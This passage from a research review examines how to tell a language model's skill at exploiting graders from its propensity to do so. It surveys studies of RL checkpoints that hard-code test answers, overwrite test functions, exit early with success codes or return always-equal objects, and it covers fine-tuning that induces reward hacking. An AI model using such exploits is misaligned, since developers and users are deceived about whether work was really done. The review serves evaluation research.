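| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant individually, so the finding depends on the pattern across all 13.

No training took place between the two columns, so the rise cannot come from new skill. If the same exploits were available in the standard variants, V3 could have used them in at least 3.9 percent of standard runs, but it did so in only 0.6 percent. In that case, the skill explanation works only if V3 was able to exploit between 3.9 and 4.3 percent of standard runs, which would be quite a coincidence. This argument relies on the exact rates, though, and the sample is small. If V3's true standard rate were 2.6 percent and R1-Zero's 10.0 percent,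 the ends of the intervals that most favour the skill explanation, V3 could have been able to exploit up to 26 percent of runs.

The exploits may not have been quite as constant as Thaman intended. The hard variants contain more decoys, and Thaman's description of the hardened environment lists decoys among the information an agent might exploit. A model that makes 23 tool calls in a folder also has more chances to find an exploit than one that makes 12. Some of the rise may therefore come from models finding more exploits rather than from a greater tendency to use them.

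The hard variants also change the apparent size of RL's effect. R1-Zero's exploit rate is 23 times V3's on standard tasks but less than six times on hard ones, while the gap between the two models grows from 13.3 to 18.4 percentage points.

Exploit rates also rose with chain length. They were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. A longer chain has more places to cheat, so some increase would occur even if the chance of cheating at each step stayed the same. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step of each family, the first that the grader checks against data the model cannot see. The model can verify its own work on the earlier steps.

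### Four pairs before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested more pairs on a wider range of behaviour: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two checkpoints of Olmo 3. They describe the second model in each pair as trained from the first. This is only loosely true for DeepSeek, because R1 was trained from the V3 base model, not the finished V3.

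One group of researchers built eight settings, most with exploits that take little skill, and accepted that such settings might miss the more complex exploits of strong models.

| Setting | Exploit | What the exploit takes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a rating link less often with hostile customers | Leaving out a link |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant | Answering "ignore" |
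| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota | Typing a few commands |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well | Picking an option |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that earns a high reward | Picking an option |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty | Working through files at a command line |
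| Livecode, easy | Passing every test, including one with a wrong answer | Writing code that passes all the tests |
| Livecode, hard | The same, on harder problems | Writing code that passes all the tests |

Exploit rates rose in every pair, by 32 percent for Olmo, 56 percent for DeepSeek and up to 170 percent for the others. These increases are relative, so a 170 percent rise makes the later model's rate 2.7 times the earlier one's. Skill alone could explain that rise if the earlier model was able to exploit its grader in at most 37 percent of runs, and could explain the 56 percent rise if the earlier model was able to in at most 64 percent. The overall figures therefore constrain the skill explanation much less than the DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero results do.

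The average rise was 301 percent in the three coding settings (data entry and the two Livecode settings) and 43 percent in the other five. The researchers suggest that coding exploits rose more because much of the RL training involved code. The later models might have exploited similar tasks during training, or ordinary training on code might have made them more likely to exploit coding tasks.

Skill is at least as plausible a reason, because the coding settings demand the most skill. In Livecode, a model has three attempts at a programming problem in which the researchers have made one test wrong. It counts as exploiting only if its code passes every test. A model that can solve the problem can add a special case for the wrong test. A model that can't must hard-code all the answers, which can be difficult because the prompt shortens long test cases. A weak model might therefore try to cheat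 every time and still have an exploit rate of zero. Skill also limits exploits in data entry, where some of the earlier models made too little progress for an exploit to be possible.

The 43 percent rise in the other settings is better evidence of a change in propensity. Any model that can answer a multiple-choice question can pick the option described in the prompt as scoring well. In the customer service setting, the model has to realise that an angry customer will probably leave a bad rating, so differences in noticing this could still affect the result. The researchers correct for some other differences in competence by subtracting the rate at which the model leaves out the link when customers are friendly, so a model that forgets the link half the time regardless of the customer's mood does not appear to be exploiting.

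In the sales setting, lack of skill could even raise the exploit rate. The model reads eight email threads. One contains a valid sale and four contain invalid ones, such as a sale that still needs a chief executive's approval. A careless model might record an invalid sale by mistake and reach its quota. If the earlier models made more of these mistakes, the measured rise understates the change in propensity.

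Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also noticed that the later models more often mentioned facts that make an exploit possible, such as that the data-entry checker would accept a summary of a missing article. They could not tell whether these models identified more of these facts or only wrote down more of their reasoning. More reasoning by the same model had a modest effect on its exploit rate. All six models tested at low and high reasoning effort exploited more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models exploited at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting.

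Some of the behaviour may also reflect unclear instructions. The default data entry prompt asks for a summary of every article. When the researchers told leading models to skip any impossible task, the exploit rate fell below 3 percent for all of them except Grok, whose rate was 7 percent. Models that stop inventing summaries when allowed to leave gaps do not seem strongly inclined to deceive the checker.

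### The Olmo pair

Olmo 3 had the smallest rise, but the figure is hard to interpret because its two checkpoints differ from the other pairs. The earlier checkpoint was trained to imitate RL-trained models, so it may already have picked up some of their behaviors. The researchers also left data entry, one of the three settings where the other pairs tended to show the largest rises, out of the Olmo comparison because the models had not learned to use tools.

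The later checkpoint also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and then RL. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, DPO produced strong gains in mathematics and code, and RL after DPO usually gave better results than RL applied directly to the fine-tuned checkpoint. Skill therefore increased at both stages, and comparing only the checkpoints before and after both stages cannot show which one raised the exploit rate.

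Comparing only two checkpoints can give a misleading picture of how training changes a behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested several Olmo 3 checkpoints on 76 tasks for instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things that would help with almost any goal, such as resources or continued operation. The behaviour appeared in 25 percent of tasks after SFT, 38 percent after DPO and 46 percent after 200 steps of RL, but in only about 12 percent at the final checkpoint. Comparing the first and last checkpoints would suggest that training steadily reduced the behaviour, while comparing the first checkpoint with step 200 would suggest that training steadily increased it. Exploit rates may not rise and fall in the same way, but if they do, a comparison of two checkpoints would not show it.

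### Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues trained their own models, so they had much more control over what happened between checkpoints. In their number puzzle, the model can cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything or by changing the puzzle into one it can solve.

The researchers first put eight models directly into RL. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the test, while the other six got better at the puzzle. After fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating, those six still had exploit rates near zero when RL began, but several rose within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exceeded 96 percent in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models remained below 20 percent. When the researchers raised the share of cheating examples to 5 percent, the smaller models also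 learned to exploit the test.

The share of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data is the more likely cause of the smaller models' exploits, though fine-tuning also teaches a model the required format and better ways of solving the puzzle, either of which might have affected RL. The researchers raised that share by removing honest examples, so the smaller models began to exploit after less practice at honest solutions.

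Before RL, the models probably knew how to carry out the exploit but rarely used it. The exploit only requires replacing the body of a function with "return True", and the 1.2 percent amounts to nearly 190 worked examples, each of which the models saw five times.

Even very rare exploits would have been enough for RL to reinforce. The researchers used batches of 32 puzzles with eight attempts at each, so 100 steps would produce 25,600 attempts. If a model cheated once in a thousand attempts, RL would reward about 26 exploits over those steps, while an evaluator who tested the same model 100 times would probably see none. The six models whose cheating rates stayed low under RL without fine-tuning may never have stumbled on an exploit for it to reward, so their low rates do not show that they were unwilling to cheat.

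The type of exploit supports this account. Models that had seen the cheating examples always rewrote the test, while those that discovered cheating during RL changed the puzzle. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct could not reach the target of 57, so it changed the target to 175, which it could reach. The first group seems to have learned a specific technique from the fine-tuning examples, and RL made those models use it much more often.

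In another experiment, the researchers added a description of the loophole to the prompt during RL, and two models exploited it nearly 100 percent of the time. When they removed the description at test time, the same models almost stopped exploiting it. A model can therefore have an exploit rate near zero even when it is almost fully able to exploit the loophole.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour spread to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They then used another language model to identify hard-coded solutions. After RL, about 40 percent of Qwen3-8B's solutions that passed the visible tests were hard-coded, compared with 12 to 17 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

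The researchers count only solutions that pass the visible tests, which leaves out runs in which the model could not write working code. But training changes which runs pass. Suppose that in 100 attempts a checkpoint passes the visible tests 40 times honestly and 10 times by cheating, so that 20 percent of its passes are cheats. If training raises the honest passes to 70 and leaves the cheats at 10, that rate falls to 12.5 percent, although the model cheats just as often.

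Among Llama's solutions that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, the share that involved cheating rose from zero to 56 percent after fine-tuning, then fell to 41 percent after RL. The fall conflicts with the researchers' statement that RL increased the rate in all models. Comparing Llama only before and after RL would have missed the larger rise after fine-tuning.

Exploit rates after RL were lower on LeetCode problems, which are harder, at 10 to 14 percent. The researchers suggest that difficulty makes exploits harder to carry out. That may be true of some exploits, but hard-coding three visible answers takes about the same effort on easy and hard problems.

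### Better starting points and controls

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) describes training Qwen3-4B with RL on LeetCode problems in an environment where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. The model learned to do so within about 80 to 100 steps in every run the researchers observed, and then exploited this loophole 79 percent of the time in evaluation. They compared the results with a useful control, a model trained with RL in a version of the environment without the loophole.

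Both models practise programming, so the comparison separates the effect of rewarding an exploit from the general effects of RL. Only one model practises the exploit, however, so the comparison does not fully separate the propensity to exploit from the skill to do so. A similar control for DeepSeek or Qwen would show whether RL raises exploit rates even when nothing in training rewards exploits, but outsiders cannot rerun those companies' training.

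A comparison is also easier to interpret when the starting checkpoint already exploits often. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), RL raised the share of responses that passed the tests from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The share that passed without being correct rose from about 39 to about 97 percent. All five repetitions showed the same changes. Greater skill at exploiting could explain this alone only if the first checkpoint had already been using almost every exploit it could. It would also have to explain why the model stopped giving correct answers to problems it had previously solved. Being better at cheating does not prevent a model from solving problems honestly, so a shift towards the exploit seems a more likely explanation, although a general loss of ability could also reduce correct answers.

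*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) starts from Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct because most later model families include RL with automatically checked answers in their standard training. A newer model might have learned to exploit graders before the experiment began, so the experiment would underestimate the effect of further RL or miss it entirely.

The choice of task can further reduce the role of skill. *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* uses puzzles in which a model sees labelled examples and must write a rule that explains them, such as "plants with purple leaves are toxic". A model can cheat by listing the plants and their labels, which passes a simple check without stating any rule. The benchmark detects this by renaming the plants and checking again. Since almost any model can copy a list of labels, models should differ very little in their ability to carry out this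 exploit.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Not held fixed | What the gap supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero (Thaman) | Base model, tasks and tools; task success was similar | All post-training; skill at noticing exploits | A difference in propensity is likely, but RL may not be its only cause |
| DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen pairs (Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues) | Model family and tasks | Coding and tool skills; other details of post-training | Some change in propensity where exploits are easy; an unclear mixture in coding |
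| Olmo 3 after SFT and after RL (Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues) | Model family and tasks | DPO as well as RL; coding skill | A combined effect of DPO and RL |
| Fine-tuned models before and after RL (Khalifa and colleagues) | Starting model, task and an easy exploit | Practice at the exploit | RL greatly increased the use of a method that the models had probably already learned |
| Fine-tuning with 1.2 and with 5 percent cheating examples (Khalifa and colleagues) | Starting model, RL procedure and number of cheating examples | Number of honest examples | The share of cheating examples can determine whether RL produces exploits in smaller models |
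| RL with and without a loophole (*Steering RL Training*) | Starting model and type of problem | Practice at the exploit | An effect of rewarding exploits, separate from RL in general |
| Frequent exploiter before and after RL (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*) | Starting model and tests | Honest problem-solving ability | A shift from honest answers to a familiar exploit |

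## Testing whether a model knows of an exploit apart from whether it uses it

DeepSeek-V3's low exploit rate in Thaman's benchmark could reflect either restraint or a failure to notice exploits. Four tests help distinguish the two. An evaluator can show the model an exploit and see whether it recognises what the exploit does, ask it to name exploits, tell it to carry one out, or give it an ordinary task and see whether it uses one unasked. Each test usually demands more of the model than the one before. The table applies them to the function that adds up squares, where a model can cheat by hard-coding the answers to the visible test cases.

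| Test | What the evaluator does | What success shows | What failure may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Shows the model the hard-coded function and asks whether it passes the tests and solves the problem | The model can tell passing from solving | Ignorance, or a misread question |
| Naming | Asks how a program could pass without solving the problem | The model can recall or devise an exploit when the subject comes up | Ignorance, or a different example came to mind |
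| Carrying out when asked | Tells the model to pass the tests by any means | The model has the skill | Lack of skill, a refusal, or too few attempts |
| Using unasked | Gives the model the task and nothing else | The model has the skill and uses it | Lack of skill, failure to notice, or restraint |

The asked rate is the share of attempts that contain an exploit when the prompt includes an instruction to look for exploits, and the unasked rate is the share when the prompt has no such instruction.

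*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* describes a recognition test for comparing checkpoints. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct by RL on programming problems with incomplete tests. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same finished solutions, some honest, some exploits and some simply wrong. They asked whether each one solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and what could explain a pass if the task was unsolved. The model saw no test results, and two other language models scored its answers from 0 to 5. Because the solutions stayed the same, a rise in the score had to come from a change in the model.

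The model first got better at judging whether solutions were correct, then at predicting the grader, and then at reasoning about exploits. Its scores predicted which checkpoints with low exploit rates would later have high ones, so a recognition test can distinguish between two checkpoints whose exploit rates are both close to zero. But explaining a finished exploit is easier than inventing one, so a model could do well on this test and still find no exploits on its own.

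*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit that used the asked test on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. Researchers told three leading models to exploit the tasks, without showing them the grader's code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22 percent. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 47 of 89. These figures count a task if any run by any of the three models found an exploit, so they aren't comparable to an unasked rate per attempt. They are also minimums, because further attempts or a stronger model might have found more.

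Combining the asked and unasked tests gives four possible results.

| | Uses the exploit unasked | Does not use it unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Carries it out when asked | Skill and propensity are both present | Restraint, or the model does not notice the exploit without prompting |
| Does not carry it out when asked | Accident, or a faulty asked test | Skill is missing and propensity is unknown |

Many early checkpoints probably belong in the bottom right cell, where the model neither knows of an exploit nor uses one. If a later checkpoint moves from there to the top left, where the model knows of an exploit and uses it, RL has certainly added skill. We can't tell whether RL also added propensity, because the early checkpoint didn't know of an exploit it could have chosen not to use. A move to the top left from the top right, where the model knows of an exploit but doesn't use it, is better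 evidence of a change in propensity.

### EleutherAI's djinn experiment

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports how often the same models know of an exploit and how often they use one. The group built a testbed called djinn with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own vulnerable checker, and a secure checker without the flaw scores the same code. Code that passes the vulnerable checker but fails the secure one is probably an exploit.

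The easiest exploit only requires the model to put a particular string in a comment. In one of the hardest, the checker computes the expected answer from the same inputs that it passes to the submitted code, so the code can replace those inputs with a case that has a known answer. Every problem description contains a hint disguised as part of a specification, a log or an error message, so that a careful reader could in principle deduce the exploit.

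The researchers began with RL on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one training run, many of the apparent exploits were honest attempts at a correct program, with bugs that the vulnerable checker had missed.

The researchers then switched to fine-tuning, training four models on 371 examples that covered 13 of the exploit types and testing them on the other 13. Two of the models ended up with about the same asked rate.

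| Model after fine-tuning | Asked rate | Unasked rate | Unasked divided by asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | about 35% | about 25% | about 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) | about 35% | under 5% | under 0.14 |

If EleutherAI had measured only how often the models used exploits unasked, GPT-OSS might have looked more skilled than Qwen. That is unlikely, because the two used exploits at equal rates when asked. Fine-tuning significantly raised the GPT-OSS models' use of unfamiliar exploits whether or not the prompt asked for them, but the Qwen models improved significantly only when asked. Practice can therefore make a model better at exploits without making it much more likely to use them unasked. EleutherAI suspects that this is also why the Qwen models were so slow to exploit during RL.

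The rate at which models find exploits when asked partly measures how reliably they can find them. Fine-tuning mostly helped the models find exploits that they could already sometimes find when asked, although they found some only after fine-tuning.

The two model families differed in many aspects of their earlier training, so comparing them cannot show what made GPT-OSS more prone to exploit. Later work supports the idea that such a tendency can spread beyond the tasks on which a model learned it. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 by RL on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks. Both models learned to exploit reliably and continued to do so in new environments with a different structure.

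### What the ratio can establish

It is tempting to read the last column of the table as the share of available exploits that each model chose to use. Splitting both rates into noticing, choosing and succeeding shows what the ratio contains:

unasked rate / asked rate = (noticing unasked / noticing asked) × (choosing unasked / choosing asked) × (succeeding unasked / succeeding asked)

Suppose a model always tries the exploits it notices when asked to look for them, and its attempts succeed equally often whether or not it is asked. Its exploit rate when not asked, divided by its rate when asked, then equals the same ratio for how often it notices exploits, multiplied by the fraction of noticed exploits it tries when not asked. A model should notice at least as many exploits when it is looking for them, so the noticing ratio is at most 1, and the fraction it tries when not asked is at least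 as large as the ratio of exploit rates.

GPT-OSS therefore used at least 71 percent of the exploits it noticed, and a ratio this high is good evidence that a model is ready to exploit. Qwen's result is less informative. If its unasked rate was 5 percent, it may have noticed every exploit it could find when asked and used one in seven, or it may equally have noticed only one in seven without prompting and used them all. A low ratio is therefore poor evidence that a model holds back.

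Asking a model to exploit the grader understates its ability if it refuses some of the requests. A model that can exploit 70 percent of tasks but refuses half the time will exploit only 35 percent when asked. If it exploits 25 percent unasked, its ratio of unasked to asked exploits is 0.71, although it uses only 36 percent of the exploits it is capable of. Base models may not follow the instruction at all, which also understates their ability. Their ratio is then too high, which could hide a real rise in propensity after RL.

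Asking a model to look for exploits also gives it permission to supply them, so a high rate of exploits in response to such requests is not evidence against its character. The request also lets the model put all its effort into the grader, whereas on an ordinary task it spends much of that effort on the problem and may solve it.

Better honest problem-solving can therefore lower the ratio, just as it can lower the exploit rate. Suppose a checkpoint exploits the grader only on tasks it fails to solve honestly, where it uses half of the exploits it could, and that solved and unsolved tasks are equally exploitable. If it solves 20 percent of tasks, its ratio is 0.4. If RL raises that to 80 percent, the ratio falls to 0.1. Using tasks with no honest solution avoids this problem.

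Honest mistakes also raise the unasked rate. Qwen 3 4B, the smallest model in EleutherAI's study, often wrote honest solutions that failed only on unusual inputs, and these passed a checker that had too few tests to catch the errors.

An intermediate prompt can separate noticing from choosing. It describes the exploit but does not ask the model to use it. These invented rates show how the calculation works:

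| Prompt | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 5% |
| Ordinary task with a description of the exploit | 20% |
| Description and a request to use the exploit | 80% |

Describing the exploit to the model raises the rate of use from 5 to 20 percent, so the model was noticing the exploit in about a quarter of ordinary runs. Once it knows about the exploit, it uses it in 20 percent of runs but could do so in 80 percent, so it chooses to exploit about a quarter of the time when it can. Dividing 5 by 80 gives about 0.06, which combines the two rates without showing either. The two estimates assume that the description informs the model without encouraging it, but a model may take an unexplained description as a hint to use the exploit or as a sign that it is being tested.

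### Giving every model the knowledge first

If the early checkpoint might not know about an exploit, an evaluator can describe the exploit to both checkpoints and compare what they do. The simplest way is to put the description in the prompt. Another is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on invented articles, papers and blog posts about the exploit, so that it knows about the exploit even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

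In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used both methods to teach models about exploits in advance. They were studying whether models that learn to exploit their graders also begin to misbehave elsewhere. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their version is particularly useful here because they measured knowledge and behaviour after training on the documents but before RL.

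They wrote about 70,000 documents describing three exploits. A program can return an object that evaluates as equal to anything the test compares it with, exit with a success code before the tests run, or change the test report to show every test as passed. They trained Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) on these documents. The Olmo models were true base models at this point and then received brief instruction tuning.

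Training on the documents taught the models about the exploits but hardly changed their behaviour. When the researchers asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned the specific exploits in 25 to 30 percent of answers, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the original models. On coding tasks whose prompts did not describe the exploits, the original models never exploited the grader, and the trained models did so at a rate that Golechha and colleagues call extremely small. Most of the trained models needed some encouragement before they exploited the grader more often.

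Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models knew of the exploits but lacked the propensity to use them. That is probably right, but some of the result could still be because the models didn't notice the exploits. They mentioned them in fewer than a third of their answers even when the question was about reward hacking, and may have thought of them far less often while solving a programming problem. Encouragement could have reminded the models of the exploits as well as making them more willing to use them.

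Another condition in the study partly removes this doubt. Its prompt described the exploits in full, so both the trained and the original models had the information. The Olmo models trained on the documents generally attempted exploits no more often than the originals, which suggests that the documents had given them little besides knowledge. The GPT-OSS models did attempt exploits more often after training on the documents. Since their originals saw the same description, this increase probably reflects greater willingness or confidence, not new information.

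After RL, the pattern surprisingly reversed. Both Olmo models learned to exploit from the documents alone, and neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers also put the exploits in the prompt during RL, all four learned. Models seem to find knowledge from documents harder to use than knowledge in the prompt, and the researchers had to change the RL settings to encourage exploration before the documents had any effect. GPT-OSS exploited readily in EleutherAI's study but did not learn to do so from the documents alone here, so a model family's tendency to exploit in one set-up is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

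Training on documents can also directly change a model's propensity to exploit its grader. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote one set of documents describing Anthropic's Claude as often reward hacking and another describing it as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations, and both used the relevant keywords about equally often. The researchers tested the models on file-processing tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults.

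| Model | Before the documents | After "often hacks" documents | After "never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| A Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The documents contained no worked examples, so the differences must come largely from their claims about Claude. A more blatant exploit, overwriting the test function, remained very rare. After a little RL on answer formatting, the Haiku model attempted it in 0.09 percent of cases if it had been trained on the "often hacks" documents and in 0.02 percent if it had been trained on neither set. More realistic post-training removed that increase, although some subtler effects remained. Hu and colleagues also found that training on the documents made the models somewhat less capable, so using such documents to equalise knowledge could also change skill.

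Documents that approve of exploits can also affect later RL. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws, then applied RL on coding problems with incorrect tests. The trained model learned to exploit faster and more reliably than the original model, and nearly every run did so within 10 to 15 steps. Jose and Stastny attribute this to both the factual knowledge and the favourable framing. The framing may have mattered more, since their RL prompt already hinted at the exploits.

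A fair comparison of an early and a late checkpoint would train both on documents that explain how an exploit works without praising it, condemning it or claiming that AI models use it. Training separate copies of both checkpoints on documents of similar length about something else would show how much of any change came from the extra training itself.

### Understanding an exploit and acting on it

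In *Mapping the Exploitation Surface* (later retitled *Invitations to Search*), Mouzouni (2026) tested whether drawing a model's attention to its grader is enough to make the model look for a way around it. Mouzouni planted a backdoor in the test program for some easy coding tasks and varied one sentence of the instructions across about 10,000 runs with seven models. The instructions always told the model to respect the rules.

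Claude Sonnet 4 tried to use the backdoor in 0 to 2 percent of runs with ordinary instructions. Instructions that made searching for hidden things part of the task raised this to as much as 40 percent. Instructions that only encouraged the model to think about how the tests worked, or to look over the files, had no detectable effect. Mouzouni concludes that models can discover such a flaw and still ignore it because using it is not part of the task as they understand it.

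This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure understanding. A run counted as exploitation if a command, file path or file contents included a word such as "bypass" or "override", so the figures measure interest in the backdoor more than successful cheating. The main study also saved no transcripts, so nobody can check whether the models in the unsuccessful conditions had worked out the flaw. Each condition had about 50 runs, and few of the individual comparisons remain significant after correction for the number of tests. Cheating also offered little advantage on tasks as simple as sorting a list.

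Skill still mattered when the instructions invited a search. Given the same invitation, Claude Sonnet 4 went after a password-like value stored in the system's settings in 68 percent of runs, but went after a flag inside a configuration file in only 2 percent. GPT-4.1 never went after the backdoor in 1,850 runs. Mouzouni rules out a lack of ability because GPT-4.1 solved every task, but solving tasks like sorting a list doesn't show that a model can find exploits. Mouzouni also reports that GPT-4.1 never looked outside the task folder, so it is at least as likely that the model didn't notice the backdoor as that it chose not to use it.

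Ozer and Nti (2026) give firmer evidence in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, because the exploits they studied took almost no skill and they kept the transcripts. They borrowed theories from criminology and registered their main predictions before collecting the coding data. They first gave models workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. Five of the models then worked on 20 small coding tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In the prompt, the researchers told the models to follow the specification without editing the tests, and added that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They counted a run as cheating if the model edited the tests or wrote code that passed the faulty one.

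| Model | Chose the shortcut in dilemmas | Cheated on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 200 | 103 of 120 |

The other two models, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cheated in 69 and 65 percent of runs. Unlike the three in the table, they had sometimes chosen shortcuts in the dilemmas, mainly when the prompt told them to imagine having human impulses.

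Across the 15 combinations of model and pressure level, the correlation between stated willingness and cheating was only 0.30 (p = 0.27). This estimate is very imprecise, and in nine of the combinations the model had never chosen a shortcut in the dilemmas, which left little variation to predict from. When Ozer and Nti added two more models, the correlation fell to 0.08. GPT-5.6 is stronger evidence than either correlation that asking a checkpoint whether it would cheat can't replace testing whether it does. It turned down every shortcut in the dilemmas and then took one in 86 percent of the coding runs.

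### Knowing that an exploit is unwanted

A model can know that an exploit works without knowing that the user objects to it. This matters for propensity because a model that thinks special-casing a test is acceptable is making a different mistake from one that knows it is cheating. METR made an early attempt to tell these apart in June 2025 by questioning o3, which rejected one cheating plan but accepted some other exploits. Answers given afterwards do not show what the model considered while it worked, and later studies have examined the model's reasoning during the run.

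*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* describes a model that used an exploit before it knew it was one. At step 40 of RL, the model used an object that compares equal to everything and believed that this was a correct solution. By step 80 it was unsure. At step 140 it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, and that it would submit it. An exploit rate would count all three cases alike, although the model knowingly deceived the grader only in the last. A checkpoint from early in training may exploit its grader because it has misunderstood what a solution is.

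Other models vary in how clearly they show that they know of an exploit. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In 404 (59 percent) of the 681 runs with reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut in its own text or questioned whether the method was valid. In 291 of those runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. Some of these agents may have been hiding what they knew was wrong, and others may have thought that a shortcut left in the data was fair to use.

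Ozer and Nti had two language models read the reasoning from all 467 cheating runs, including those from the two added models. In 97 percent of the runs, the cheating model recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification, but in only 34 percent did it describe its own approach as a hack, hard-coding or cheating. The 97 percent figure shows that the models knew the test and the specification disagreed, but not that they knew which one the user cared about, since the prompt made passing every test the condition for acceptance.

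The researchers then added a sentence saying that the specification took priority, that the model should leave a contradictory test failing, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. The five models that had cheated did so in 88 percent of comparable runs without the sentence and in none of 200 runs with it. Much of the original cheating therefore depended on unclear priorities, as did some of the invented summaries in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' data-entry task. But the two Claude models had resolved the same ambiguity honestly without the added sentence, so models differ in how they act when the rule is unstated.

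The added sentence supplies missing knowledge, but it also forbids the exploit and promises that an honest failure will be accepted, either of which could change a model's choice. An evaluator could separate these effects by stating only what the user wants in one version of the prompt and adding the prohibition and the promise in others. If a later checkpoint still exploits more than an earlier one when both know what the user wants, misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the difference. If the difference disappears only when the prompt forbids the exploit, the cause may be that RL made the later checkpoint better at following instructions.

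## Eliciting earlier checkpoints more strongly

Telling a model to exploit its grader measures its skill at doing so only if the model can follow the instruction, and a base model often can't. It may respond by writing more instructions, leave out the markers that a script uses to find the answer, describe a tool call without making one, or keep writing after it has finished the solution. These failures all score zero, and an evaluator who mistakes them for a lack of skill may conclude that RL taught the model to exploit its grader when it only taught the model to respond in a form that can be scored.

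Formatting alone can account for most of an apparent gain from RL. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by RL on mathematics and graded its answers with a strict grader, which required a correct answer inside the right tags, and a lenient one, which required only a correct answer. RL raised the strict score from 5.0 to 17.5 percent and tag use from 9.2 to 53.3 percent, while the lenient score changed much less. They then went back to the original model and strengthened the internal features that RL had amplified, which mostly concerned layout, such as step breaks and answer markers. This raised the original model's strict score to 19.2 percent without further training.

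Models can also fail because they run out of tokens before finishing an answer. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with the reasoning models they started from. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per answer, 82 percent of the change in score came from how often the model finished. On the problems where RL seemed to help at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models solved 44 percent and the RL models 68 percent, but the starting models solved 80 percent when given 64,000 tokens. An early checkpoint that writes at length before reaching its exploit needs a similarly high limit.

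### Prompts, wrappers and sampling

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The mildest method is to put a few worked examples in the prompt, which show a base model what an answer looks like and where to stop. Examples can also teach a way of reasoning, so *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) left them out of its comparison of base and RL-trained models. When measuring exploit rates, the safest examples are honest solutions to unrelated tasks, because an example that contains an exploit shows the model that exploits exist and implies that they are welcome.

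A wrapper, or scaffold, is a program around the model that reads its output, runs its tool calls and returns the results. It can greatly affect how well the model performs. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes an older case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of a set of software-repair tasks with a simple wrapper and 62.2 percent with the best public wrapper. Much of the benefit may come from simple techniques. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) examines 72 wrappers and finds that nearly all of them enforce the answer format and use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

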